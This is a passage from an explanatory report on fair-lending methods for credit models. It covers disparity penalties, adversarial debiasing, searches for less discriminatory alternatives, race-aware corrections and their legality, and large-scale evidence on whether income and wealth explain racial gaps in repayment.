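The lender chooses k. Setting it to zero optimizes the model for accuracy alone, and raising it narrows the gap but reduces accuracy. In the savings example without the postcode, the weight on low savings is 8/(1 + k) points, and the gap is half of that. With k at 1/3, the weight is 6, which is the real effect of low savings, and the gap is 3 points. With k at 1, the weight is 4, so the model understates the real effect, and the gap is 2 points. A lender watching the gap shrink could not tell when the proxy effect had gone, and would need a method that targets the proxy effect itself to find that point.

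Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification*, apply a similar trade-off to the ranges into which a model divides each variable. Suppose people with $500 in savings default almost as often as people with $1,500 but are much more likely to belong to group B. Merging the ranges that contain these amounts reduces accuracy only slightly and removes a clue to group membership. They tested the method on simulated credit applications and on real data about reoffending, so how well it works on real loans is still unknown.

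Adversarial debiasing uses a second model, the adversary, which predicts an applicant's group from the credit model's score. Training alternates between the two. The adversary learns to predict the group better, and then the credit model adjusts to reduce

prediction loss − α × adversary's loss.

The minus sign means the credit model does better in training when the adversary does badly. In the table of two equally accurate models, an adversary that saw only the first model's approvals and rejections would guess the group correctly 65% of the time. With the second model, it would be right 55% of the time, not much better than chance. The number α sets how much accuracy the credit model may lose to make the adversary's guesses less accurate. If α is too large, the model can give everyone the same score, which reveals nothing about race or risk.

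One engineer in the interviews found adversarial training far more effective than drop-one analysis. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents it as the online lender's own approach, adopted after early attempts that included removing variables. Like the penalty, adversarial training acts only on the scores, so a model could satisfy the adversary by using a postcode to offset the effect of savings, as the reweighted model does.

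Lenders can also leave the model unchanged and set a separate cutoff for each race. This differs from changing the model because it requires knowing the race of every new applicant.

| Method | Race data on past borrowers | Race of each new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or swapping variables | To compare finished models | Not needed |
| Reweighting | To set the weights before training | Not needed |
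| Disparity penalty | Throughout training | Not needed |
| Adversarial debiasing | Throughout training | Not needed |
| Separate cutoffs | To choose the cutoffs | Needed for the decision |

A lender that sets separate cutoffs by race could approve one applicant and reject another with an identical file because of race, which Regulation B forbids. The other methods give identical files identical scores. Many lenders still avoid using race in training because they fear that this would also count as disparate treatment.

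### Proving that no better model exists

If any of these searches fails, a more thorough one might have succeeded. Gillis and colleagues designed a method that can also prove a negative, at least for linear models, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of the variables is high enough. It looks for the weights that

minimise the disparity between groups,

provided that the new model

- rejects no larger a share of repayers than the lender's current model, and
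- approves no larger a share of defaulters.

These conditions are stricter than equal accuracy because they rule out models that would require the lender to accept more defaults in exchange for fewer wrongful rejections. The second model in the earlier example would meet them because it makes exactly as many mistakes of each kind as the first.

The method gives each past applicant a variable that equals 1 if a candidate model misclassifies that person and 0 otherwise. An optimisation program then divides the possible weights into regions, calculates the smallest disparity that each region could contain, and discards regions that cannot beat the best model so far. It keeps track of the smallest disparity it has found and a lower limit that no linear model can beat. If the two are equal, the search is complete. If the lower limit reaches the disparity of the lender's current model, no fairer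 linear model exists for those data.

An outside auditor could search for a fairer model of similar accuracy without seeing the lender's model, using only that model's overall error rates and a set of applicants with known outcomes and racial groups. But a certificate that no better model exists would cover only linear models, the variables tested and those applicants. A model with a different structure or new data might still be fairer.

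Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets, comparing men with women or people with and without thin credit files, but not racial groups. They found a fairer model every time, and in 14 audits their program proved within an hour that it had found the best one. When they applied the new models to people outside the audit data, the disparity was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits.

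The conditions that protect the lender held less well. In all 12 audits on the two credit datasets, the new model approved a larger share of eventual defaulters than the original when tested on new applicants. In most of these cases it also rejected fewer repayers, so the overall cost to the lender is unclear. But by the study's standard, a model that approves more defaulters is not an acceptable alternative. The smaller credit dataset has only 1,000 people, so a search for the best model will partly fit chance patterns in the data.

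The result also depends on how disparity is measured. Gillis and colleagues compared how often the model rejected people in each group who would have repaid. Caro and Nelson (2024) write in *The Arity of Disparity* that the traditional legal analysis tests only whether groups receive equal decisions. A model could improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

### When a fairer model exists

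Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, ask when accuracy makes a disparity unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as

U = (share of repayers approved) − λ × (share of defaulters approved),

where λ reflects how much a bad loan costs. Suppose group A repays more often than group B. Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule with equal approval rates and no loss of usefulness exists if, and only if, the current model's U is no higher than

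1 − min(group A's size / number of repayers, λ × group B's size / number of defaulters) × (difference in repayment rates).

In the first section's example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve the 920 people in group A and the 875 in group B who will repay. It could equalise the approval rates by rejecting 45 of the repayers in group A, which would lower U from 1 to 0.975 if λ is 1. The lender's actual model has a U of only 0.37, so it is far from this limit.

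This refutes the claim that equal approval rates must reduce accuracy when repayment rates differ. But the theorem covers every possible way of approving and rejecting these people, including rules that require knowing in advance who will repay. The lender in the example can sort applicants into only two risk levels. Without better data, it cannot tell which high-risk applicants in group B will repay.

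Even when a fairer model exists, it may be hard to find. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They also show that a lender with full information about its applicants could get as close to the best rule as it liked with manageable computation. Computational difficulty is therefore a weak excuse for missing a large improvement, though real lenders never have full information.

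### Whether the improvement lasts

A fairer model is useful only if it stays fairer with new applicants, and Laufer and colleagues show how easily past data can mislead about this. If no two applicants have identical files, one can write a rule that memorises a first set of people and approves only those who repaid, then approves everyone in a second set. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for lending. They conclude that a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and be more sceptical if the alternative is much more complex than the lender's model.

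They also tested a simple search that trains up to 100 versions of a model, picks the one with the smallest disparity on one set of people, and measures that version's disparity on another set. On a large dataset used to predict income, choosing among random forests reduced the gap in selection rates by about 1 percentage point and made the model slightly more useful. Choosing among logistic regressions reduced the gap by 1.7 points but made the model less useful. On a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, the search produced no reliable improvement.

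Even on the large dataset, the random forest that the search selected had the smallest disparity among new people only 37% of the time. An honest lender will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Black and colleagues suggest that such a model might be evidence against the lender, but this would be unfair if the lender could not have known at the time that the model was fairer. It could also discourage lenders from searching, since every extra candidate could be used against them in court.

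### When a lender may stop

Sceptics also complain that a duty to search has no natural end, because the next model could always be a little better. Hays and colleagues propose that a lender stop when the expected benefit of training one more model is less than the cost.

The lender can't know that benefit exactly, but it can calculate a limit. Suppose it has trained n models by the same randomised process. With 95% confidence, the chance that the next model will have a smaller disparity than the best so far is at most

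1 − (20(n − 1) + 1)^(−1/(n − 1)).

After 100 models, the chance that one more will have a smaller disparity than the best so far is at most 7.4%. An improvement can't be larger than the remaining disparity, so if the best model has a gap of 10 points, one more model will reduce it by at most 0.74 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit for the same gap is about 0.1 points. These limits hold even if the lender checks them after every model. If the lender measures disparities on a limited sample, the limits also depend on an assumption about how much of the best result is due to luck.

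In their experiments, the true benefit of training another model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and each model cost about $0.00004 to train. Larger commercial models would cost more. The calculation also applies only to repeating the same process. It could show that further retraining is pointless, but it could not rule out gains from recording rent payments or predicting a different outcome.

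### What counts as comparable

Neither statute settles how much accuracy a lender must give up. Some courts in employment cases have required an alternative to be "equally effective". HUD rejected that standard for housing, and in 2023 it said an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more. In its cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota, the CFPB identified alternatives to dealer markups that would have reduced the companies' interest revenue.

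Upstart's case shows how hard it is to agree on how large a difference in performance is acceptable. An independent monitor examined the company's model with its permission and found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor tried other combinations of variables and settings and found several models with smaller disparities. Their measured performance differed slightly from the original model's but was within the margin of uncertainty around its result. The monitor argued that Upstart could accept any model within that margin, since it had accepted the same uncertainty when it adopted the original.

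Upstart replied that this approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The work had taken most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

The monitor's standard could let in a clearly worse model when the test sample is small, because a small sample produces a wide margin. Two models tested on the same loans can also be compared more precisely than their separate margins suggest, because the same chance repayments and defaults affect both results.

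But some lenders accept no loss of accuracy. A participant in the interviews by Black, Bogen and colleagues said developers would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. Another asked why a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Lenders tolerate that decline partly because retraining is expensive, so the two cases differ somewhat, but their tolerance still undermines the claim that every tiny loss matters.

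Some lenders convert the loss of accuracy into money. If a lender has $1 billion in equal-sized loans and loses 60 cents of every dollar lent to a defaulter, one additional default per 1,000 loans costs $600,000. In the interviews, the business side usually decided whether such a cost was acceptable, and executives could overrule the fair-lending team if they took responsibility for the legal risk.

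## The case for using race in training to remove its influence

A lender that uses a disparity penalty can narrow a racial gap without knowing whether it has removed the proxy effect. Supporters of using race in training argue that a lender can instead measure how much of a variable's weight comes from race and remove only that part.

### Fitting with race and scoring without it

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed the method that Prince and Schwarcz called promising. It addresses contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores, which help predict an outcome but also correlate with traits that firms may not use. Under the method, a firm includes the forbidden trait in training, then gives every new applicant the same value for it, usually the population average.

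In the savings example, a regression that includes the group recovers the real effects of savings and group membership:

risk = 4% + 6% × (low savings) + 4% × (group B).

Half the applicants belong to group B, so the lender enters 0.5 for everyone, which adds 2 points to each prediction.

| | Applicants | True risk | Race-blind model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, adequate savings | 750 | 4% | 5% | 6% |
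| Group A, low savings | 250 | 10% | 13% | 12% |
| Group B, adequate savings | 250 | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| Group B, low savings | 750 | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| Average, group A | 1,000 | 5.5% | 7% | 7.5% |
| Average, group B | 1,000 | 12.5% | 11% | 10.5% |

The gap between the groups' average predictions falls from 4 points to 3. The remaining 3 points come from savings themselves, and the method does not remove them.

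The correction narrows the gap more when the lender has richer data. Adding a postcode widened the race-blind model's gap to 7 points. If each area had residents from each group, a regression that included race would give the postcode no weight, and the corrected gap would still be 3 points.

### What the correction costs

The corrected model understates group B's risk, predicting an average default rate of 10.5% when the actual rate is 12.5%, and overstates group A's by the same amount. Its predictions differ from applicants' true risk by an average of 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the race-blind model. Banning savings as an input would raise the average error to 4 points. This fits Pope and Sydnor's claim that their method preserves more accuracy than banning contentious variables.

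Under the loan costs assumed earlier, the lender would charge 8.1% to people with adequate savings and 12.7% to low savers, instead of 7.4% and 13.6%. It would earn about 0.7 cents more than it needs on each dollar lent to people with adequate savings, and lose about as much on each dollar lent to low savers. It could break even if both groups kept borrowing, but a competitor with a race-blind model could offer 7.4% to everyone with adequate savings.

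The correction also doesn't help every member of group B. The 250 with adequate savings would pay more, and the 250 low savers in group A would pay less.

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) tested the method on predictions of whether New York City defendants would miss a court date, using about 264,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. Black defendants missed court 3.5 percentage points more often than white defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black defendants made up 63.6% of those released when the model used race openly, 69.5% with a race-blind model, and 70.4% with the corrected model.

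The last step would have meant releasing an estimated 3,500 more Black defendants over the period, but most of the change came from leaving race out. Bail decisions differ from lending decisions, but in both, the correction may have little effect if race itself adds little to the prediction.

### Learning from one group only

Yang and Dobbie also propose training a model only on white people and applying it to everyone. Race can't distort the weights of such a model because everyone in the training data has the same race. They see a further advantage where past discrimination has distorted minorities' records. If police arrest Black people more readily, an arrest record is weaker evidence of a Black defendant's behaviour, and a model trained on white defendants won't learn from Black defendants' records.

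A model trained on white defendants still uses the same inputs when it scores a Black defendant. In lending, a model trained on white borrowers would penalise a Black tenant whose years of prompt rent payments never reached the credit bureaus. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that neither of their methods corrects inputs that measure people badly.

The choice of training group also matters when a variable has a different effect in each group. In the New York data, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 2.6 points in a model trained on both groups, but by 1.2 points in the model trained only on white defendants.

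Suppose, similarly, that low savings added 3 points of risk in group A, where most people can turn to relatives, and 9 points in group B. If a lender scored everyone as a member of group A, the gap due to savings would be 1.5 points. It would be 4.5 points if the lender scored everyone as a member of group B, and 3 points if it averaged the two scores. Each method would give the same score to people with identical files, and the statistics alone can't establish which one has removed race's influence.

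### Flexible models

The method is simplest in a regression, where race has a single weight. A boosted-tree model can use race in hundreds of small trees, each time in combination with other variables. Entering the population average for race is also a problem in these models, because a tree that splits applicants by membership in group B only separates members from non-members, so a value of 0.5 sends everyone down the same branch. A lender can avoid this by scoring each applicant once as a member of each group and averaging the results.

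A more serious problem is that a flexible model may not use race even when it is included in the training data. Training optimizes for accurate predictions, and race adds very little accuracy if a postcode and a few other variables already reveal an applicant's group. The model may then keep using those variables as proxies for race, and entering the same race for everyone would not remove that effect.

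Yang and Dobbie discuss an experiment in which Gillis fitted a lasso regression, which drops variables that contribute little, to random samples of the training data. The regression kept race in some samples and dropped it in others, and the weight on race varied when it was kept. Gillis concluded that using race in training to remove its influence goes wrong with machine learning.

Yang and Dobbie reply that a firm can remove race from each input before training by subtracting the part that race predicts, then give the algorithm only the adjusted inputs. This stops the algorithm from choosing between race and its proxies, but two difficulties remain.

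One limitation is that adjusting each variable separately misses combinations that reveal group membership. In the earlier example of two cities and two phone companies, neither variable correlated with group membership on its own. Subtracting group averages would therefore leave both unchanged, and a decision tree could still identify the group from the two together.

The other difficulty is how to score new applicants. If the lender subtracted the group average from their data too, it would need to know each applicant's race and would treat applicants differently because of it. In the savings example, the model would predict 13.5% for a low saver in group A and 10.5% for one in group B. Applying the model to unadjusted data avoids this, and a plain regression would still have the right weights. A flexible model, however, would be making predictions from data unlike the data it was trained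 on.

Training on one group alone avoids both problems. Within group A, the combination of city and phone company has no connection with default, so even a very flexible model has nothing to learn from it. The drawbacks are that the training set is smaller and the model does not account for how group B's circumstances differ.

### A causal version for alternative data

*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) applies the same idea to data that lenders often avoid, such as education and zip code. In Lam's causal diagram, zip code can be linked to creditworthiness in two ways. Local economic conditions affect residents' finances, which Lam considers a legitimate connection, and race affects both where people live and their finances. Including race in training is meant to separate these two links, and the lender then scores every applicant as though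 they were white.

Variables with no plausible effect on creditworthiness, such as hair length or taste in music, stay out of the model. Lam concedes that controlling for race removes only one source of misleading correlation, so the remaining weight on a zip code may not be its true causal effect.

In the savings example, scoring everyone as a member of group A gives predictions of 4% and 10%. The gap is still 3 points, but the average prediction is 7% although 9% of applicants default. The lender would have to add 2 points to every score to cover its losses.

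Lam's method needs members of both groups at each value of a variable. Very few white students attend historically Black colleges, so a model cannot separate the effect of attending one on repayment from the effect of being Black. Lam would remove or replace those values and keep the rest of the education variable. The method fails for the same reason on the perfectly segregated postcode in the savings example, where no regression can separate the effect of living in the area from the effect of group membership.

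Lam tested the approach on a federal survey of mortgage borrowers, counting a payment 60 or more days late as a default. The first boosted-tree model used every variable, including race. The second left out race and the 89 of 1,012 variables that correlated even weakly with being Black. The third used every variable in training but treated every applicant as white when scoring them. Over 30 runs, the third model recovered most of the accuracy that the second had lost.

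This shows that the deleted variables were useful, but not that their proxy effects were gone. Lam compared the models by AUC, and a model that kept strong proxies would also score well on that measure.

### Testing for a proxy

Pope and Sydnor's method can also serve as a test for proxies, which works like the Federal Reserve staff's test for a differential effect.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found that auditors can easily get the statistics of this test wrong. The usual formula treats the two fitted models as independent, although both describe the same prices, so it overstates how much the shift could be due to chance. In quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the usual formula flagged none of the insurers. Huang and Hooker's corrected formula showed a statistically significant shift at all 34, and at 16 the shift was also large enough to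 matter under the test's standard. Huang and Hooker present these results as an illustration because the data described zip codes and relied on estimated demographics.

Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a related test. The lender measures how well a variable predicts default among all applicants, then among applicants of a single demographic group. First names might predict default overall because people called James and Mary tend to be older than people called Michael and Jessica. Among people of the same age, the names would not predict default, so the test would mark them as a likely proxy.

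The test in Sharma's November 2026 paper ignores default and looks only at how strongly a variable's values indicate group membership. For a numerical variable, the lender can divide applicants into ten equal ranges, calculate the group's share of each, and flag the variable if the highest share reaches a threshold T. The threshold depends on the group's share of all applicants, p, and on B, the strength of evidence the lender requires:

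T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp).

The range must be B times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of applicants, but 37% for a group that makes up 3% of them.

The test's result depends largely on the choice of B. Low savings are three times as common in group B as in group A, so they would pass easily with B set at 19, although a quarter of their weight in the race-blind model is proxy effect. The shop in the first section, whose whole weight was proxy effect, had four times as many Black customers as white ones and would also pass. Sharma leaves the choice to the lender and suggests using already accepted variables, such as credit scores, as a guide, which would build existing practice into the lender's standard.

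### Changing a variable instead of deleting it

Lenders usually delete a variable that they judge to be a proxy. Sharma's alternative is to adjust it. The simplest case is to cap the length of a credit history, so that very long histories no longer reveal an applicant's age but shorter ones remain informative. For other variables, an algorithm called an adjuster learns the change:

adjusted value = original value + correction based on the applicant's other data.

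Training looks for corrections that keep down

(largest share of the group in any range)² + λ × (average squared correction).

The larger λ is, the closer the adjusted variable stays to the original. Training the adjuster requires data on each person's group. After training, the adjuster calculates each new applicant's correction without that information, and the credit model receives only the adjusted value.

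Sharma first tried this on synthetic data, with a group that made up a fifth of the population and B set at 19. Every variable that the test had flagged passed after adjustment. The group's largest share of any range fell from between 83% and 95% to at most 45%.

The adjusted variables also remained useful. When the original variable was a strong predictor, including it raised AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 compared with deleting it, and the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of that gain. When the original was a weak predictor, the gain was at most 0.012, and the adjusted version kept 39% to 137% of it, which suggests that much of the variation was chance.

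The second trial used real census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. People in the census category "some other race" made up 11.7% of the sample, but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Sharma set B at 3, which made the threshold 28%, so education counted as a proxy. At the synthetic trial's B of 19, the threshold would have been 72% and the test would not have flagged education. Deleting education lowered AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. With a neural network as the adjuster, the three stronger settings kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that deletion lost, while random noise that hid the group to the same degree removed nearly all of it.

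Neither trial used loan data. Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, although Sharma says the paper does not describe the company's practice.

The framework also tests one variable at a time. In the earlier example of 25 weak clues, each clue was 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other, so each would pass at a B of 3. Yet together they were enough to identify a person's group 85% of the time. Sharma acknowledges this limit and would rely on tests for disparate impact to catch harmful combinations.

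The adjuster depends on such combinations. To hide an applicant's group, it has to infer the group from the applicant's other data, and in the synthetic trial Sharma supplied two variables that together indicated group membership. The credit model also receives those variables, so it could still infer the group from them. Two applicants with the same education could also get different adjusted values because their other data suggest different groups.

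### Training on imputed race

Outside mortgage lending, all these methods usually have to rely on imputed race, and its errors weaken the correction.

Suppose that, in the savings example, the imputation randomly puts one in five members of each group into the wrong group. A regression using these labels would estimate the effect of group membership at about 2 points of risk instead of 4, and would shift much of the difference to low savings. The weight on low savings would be 7.4, compared with 8 in the race-blind model and a true effect of 6, so the correction would remove less than a third of the proxy effect. Even with one error in ten, the weight would be 6.9. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels would not fix this, because savings would still contain information about group membership that the probabilities lacked.

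The same errors distort an audit of the finished model. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that each imputed group contains people from several real groups, so the measured differences are mixtures of the real ones. If two groups were the same size and one label in five was wrong, the measured gap would be 60% of the true gap, so an auditor could approve a model that still had a large disparity.

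But errors in real data are not random, and they can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and local car-insurance premiums, and found that imputation errors varied with a zip code's racial make-up and economic conditions. Imputation based on addresses identifies Black people most reliably in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those areas are also poorer, the people labelled Black will be poorer on average than Black people as a whole. Some earlier mortgage studies they review overstated racial gaps for similar reasons, while others understated them.

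Sharma suggests lowering the test's threshold to allow for imputation errors. Suppose the method gives true members of a group an average probability of 90% of belonging to it, and gives everyone else 10%. A range in which 95% of people belong to the group will then appear to have only 86% members. A lender could use 86% as its threshold if the errors are unrelated to the variable being tested. That assumption fails for zip codes, because the imputation uses people's addresses.

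### Whether training with race is disparate treatment

Lam accepts that Regulation B's ban on considering race may forbid the method. However, Lam objects that the regulation lets a lender use race to detect discrimination after a decision but not to prevent it beforehand.

Yang and Dobbie give the fullest defence of using race in training. They argue that equal-protection law forbids treating people differently because of race, and that the corrected model prevents this. It gives any two people with the same file the same score, and that score no longer depends on weights inflated by race. They reject Prince and Schwarcz's remark that the process itself "explicitly discriminates" by protected group.

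Proponents also cite cases in which officials may take account of race without having to meet the strictest constitutional test. The census can ask about it, police can include it in a suspect's description, and legislators can be aware of it when drawing electoral districts. These comparisons are imperfect because census answers and police descriptions don't set the weights in a formula later used to judge everyone.

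Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expected courts to be less receptive, warning that judges would probably see race-aware methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". In university admissions cases, courts had increasingly required individual consideration of each applicant and ruled out numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Pope and Sydnor's method gives race a numerical weight during training, but it then enters the same value for everyone, so the weight does not separate applicants.

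The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions strengthened the opponents' case. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* explains the Court's reasoning that when places are limited, an advantage for one race is a disadvantage for another. Opponents could apply this reasoning to the savings example, where the correction lowers group B's average prediction by half a point and raises group A's by the same amount. A defender could answer that the people whose scores get worse are those with adequate savings, 250 of whom are in group B.

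The Court also wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". On one reading, a lender that may not openly subtract points from Black applicants' predicted risk may not design a model's weights to do so either. But a lender that uses a postcode variable it knows to be a proxy for race is also doing indirectly what it may not do directly. The Court was concerned with deliberate evasion, so this reply is strongest against lenders that have tested their models and found a proxy effect.

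The method's legality therefore depends largely on what a court takes the lender's goal to be. Fagan reads the ruling to mean that a university's reasons for considering race don't matter if its goal is unlawful. If a court decided that a lender wanted equal results by race, good intentions would not make the method lawful. A lender using Pope and Sydnor's correction would have a good answer to that charge, because the correction leaves the 3-point gap that comes from savings. Reweighting loans until the groups' default rates match is harder to defend this way.

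The timing of a correction could matter too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that no Black candidates would be promoted immediately. Yang and Dobbie cite the case as a reason to doubt the legality of separate cutoffs for each race. A lender that corrects its model before anyone applies is in a stronger position than the city was, because no applicant loses a result they had already earned.

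None of these decisions settles the matter for private lenders. The admissions ruling concerned universities, and Yang and Dobbie wrote mainly about government decisions under the Constitution, whereas the Equal Credit Opportunity Act governs lenders. The 2026 federal rule has also weakened a lender's possible defence that it must use race in training to avoid disparate-impact liability under Regulation B. Sharma wrote that November that the legality of using demographic data during model development was still not definitively established.

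A cautious lender can use race only to test which variables act as proxies for it, and then delete those variables. Fagan imagines a bank whose model uses changes of surname and the number of joint accounts to predict default. Once a statistician adds marital status, both lose all their predictive power, so the bank would have good reason to remove them. Savings are a harder case because they keep 6 of their 8 points after race is added to the model, and a lender that deleted them would lose information that has nothing to do with race.

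## Whether income and wealth explain the racial gap in repayment

In the savings example, the proxy effect depended on c, the extra default risk in group B among applicants whose recorded finances were the same. If income and wealth explained the whole racial gap in default, c would be zero for a lender that recorded both well. Race would not help predict default once income and wealth were known, and Prince and Schwarcz's condition for unavoidable proxying would not be met.

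The most detailed evidence comes from *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), which linked credit files, census records and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. The main sample is people born between 1978 and 1985, whom the researchers also linked to their parents' incomes. The researchers took race from people's own census answers, which avoids the errors of imputed race.

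### Scores and missed payments

Bakker and colleagues used VantageScore 4.0, a common credit score that runs from 300 to 850. Its formula uses only data from the credit file and excludes race, income, address and age. In the table, "seriously late" means at least 90 days behind on a debt or bill at some point in a four-year period.

| | Average score, 2020 | Seriously late by age 30 | Seriously late in the four years after scoring 650 |
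|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% | 39% |
| White | 719 | 36% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% | 52% |
| Black | 621 | 73% | 61% |

The gap between Black and white people's average credit scores is 95 points at age 25 and still 92 points at age 60. People whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes average 630, compared with 740 for those from the top fifth, but parental income doesn't account for the racial gap. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income have about the same average score as white people whose parents were at the 25th.

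A lack of accounts doesn't explain the gap either. By age 30, 94% of Black people have a credit file, and they average 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white people. Bakker and colleagues attribute 65% of the gap in young adults' scores to missed payments, and at most another 12% to parents adding their children to a credit card, which can improve the child's score.

Most of the missed payments are on bills rather than loans. More than 36% of Black 30-year-olds had unpaid phone, electricity, gas or similar bills that had gone to debt collectors, and 24% had unpaid medical bills. Only 15% were seriously late on a credit card and 10% on a car loan. The study therefore measures more than loan default, and a person who leaves a phone bill unpaid may still keep up with a mortgage.

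### How much income and savings explain

Differences in income could explain about 15% of the 37-point gap in missed payments. Bakker and colleagues compared people of the same race, hometown and parental income, and found that each additional percentile of household income was associated with a 0.35-point lower chance of being seriously late. Black people's incomes were on average about 16 percentiles below white people's, which would account for about 5.5 points of the gap. For income to explain the whole gap at that rate, the two averages would have to be 106 percentiles apart, which is impossible.

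They then repeated the calculation with more detailed measures.

| Measures used | People in the sample | Share of the Black-white gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average income, 2004–2008 | 26 million | 15% |
| Income in each of those years | 26 million | 18% |
| Full sequence of income deciles over those years | 26 million | 19% |
| Income in each year, 2004–2020 | 26 million | 32% |
| Yearly income, liquid savings and total wealth | 7,200 | 33% |
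| The same, without people living with their parents | 1,900 | 30% |

The wealth figures come from a Census Bureau survey of household assets and debts. The last row leaves out people who lived with their parents because the survey would have counted their parents' wealth as their own.

Bakker and colleagues conclude that observed income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the repayment gaps by race, parental income and hometown. They call this an upper limit because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages, such as more education, that also help them pay on time. The calculation attributes some of the effect of those advantages to income.

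The gap also persists among high earners. Among people whose household income exceeded $300,000 in every year from 2004 to 2008, Black people were 37 percentage points more likely than white people to have been seriously late, the same gap as in the whole sample. But that group included only 4,100 people of all races. Among the 232,000 whose income stayed above $100,000, the gap was 22 points, a more reliable estimate because the group is larger. The smaller gap suggests that money could matter more than the 15% estimate implies, although people with incomes that high in their twenties are unusual in other ways too.

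### What the records miss

The upper limit holds only if the measures of income and wealth are accurate, because errors in them reduce the share of the gap they appear to explain. Suppose half the variation in recorded savings within each racial group were random error. A calculation using savings alone would then estimate only half their real effect on missed payments, and so would explain only half as much of the racial gap as it should.

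Several of the measures are rough. Tax records give income by the year, so they don't show whether someone's wages stopped for two months. Anyone who filed no return and had no wage statement from an employer counts as having no income. The survey asked about savings in 2003 or 2004, but people could miss payments until 2008, by which time they might have spent those savings. The researchers' other wealth measures, which cover the whole sample, are home values and retirement contributions, and both are hard to draw on when a bill is due.

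Income is a less reliable measure of financial resources for young people. The youngest people in the sample were about 19 in 2004, when a student from a rich family and a shop assistant from a poor one could report the same income. Income in 2020 predicted missed payments between 2004 and 2008 better than income at the time did. Later income can't have paid those earlier bills, but Bakker and colleagues suggest it may be a better indicator of underlying factors that raise both earnings and repayment. One such factor could be family wealth, which would be a financial explanation that the tax records missed.

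Sudden expenses are also missing from the records, so the researchers asked about them in an online survey of 702 Black and white adults aged 22 to 30. Black respondents were about 5 percentage points more likely to have had an unexpected childcare or school expense, and the difference was about the same for fines or legal bills. Sudden expenses explained less than 24% of the gaps in repayment between groups.

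Some evidence also weighs against a purely financial explanation. Bakker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people received $1,000 a month for three years and did not fall behind on payments significantly less often. Three years of extra income is not the same as having wealth or a family that can help, but if a shortage of cash caused most missed payments, $36,000 should have made a visible difference.

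The 10% to 35% range is therefore a good estimate of how much of the repayment gap yearly income and a single record of savings can explain, but a less reliable upper limit on how much all financial factors can explain. The distinction matters less to lenders because most have no better measure of an applicant's family wealth than these researchers had, and many have a worse one.

### People who moved as children

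Parents' credit scores explain 37% of the racial gap, more than people's own incomes do. This led Bakker and colleagues to ask whether people acquire financial habits, or something else that affects repayment, where they grow up.

To test whether where people grow up affects how often they repay, the researchers studied about 5.2 million people whose parents had moved between counties exactly once, and compared those who had moved at different ages. Comparing repayment rates across hometowns wouldn't have isolated this effect, because people from different hometowns differ in many other ways. Suppose several families move from a county where 50% of people keep up with their payments to one where 60% do. If growing up in the second county makes a difference, children who were younger when they arrived should repay more often as adults, because they spent longer there.

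When children moved to a county with higher repayment, each additional year there until about age 25 raised their adult repayment rate by about 0.02 points for every 1-point difference between the old and new counties. With a 10-point difference, a child who moved as a newborn would become about 5 points more likely to repay, and one who moved at 15 about 2 points more likely. The researchers infer that childhood exposure accounts for roughly half of the differences in repayment between hometowns.

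The method assumes that families who move to better-repaying counties when their children are small do not differ, in some other way that affects repayment, from families who make the same kind of move when their children are older. It does not require families to choose where to live at random. Bakker and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing siblings, who have the same parents but were different ages at the move, and got almost the same result. They also found that how long before a child's birth the parents had moved made no difference, as one would expect if the effect comes from living in a place. Adult income accounted for only about a tenth of the effect.

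The evidence on race is less direct. White people who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and in DuPage County, Illinois, repay at similar rates, but Black people from Norfolk repay at a rate 32 points higher than Black people from DuPage. When Bakker and colleagues predicted movers' repayment separately by race, children's outcomes followed those of local people of their own race much more closely than those of the other race. The estimates imply that if a Black child and a white child both grew up in a county where the racial gap was 10 points smaller, their own gap as adults would shrink by about 3 points. The researchers consider this suggestive, and it doesn't show that childhood explains half of the national racial gap.

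If childhood surroundings do affect repayment, a model could pick up the effect only through other variables, including any that indicate race, because credit files don't record where someone grew up. Prince and Schwarcz call this opaque proxying.

### Relatives, knowledge and habits

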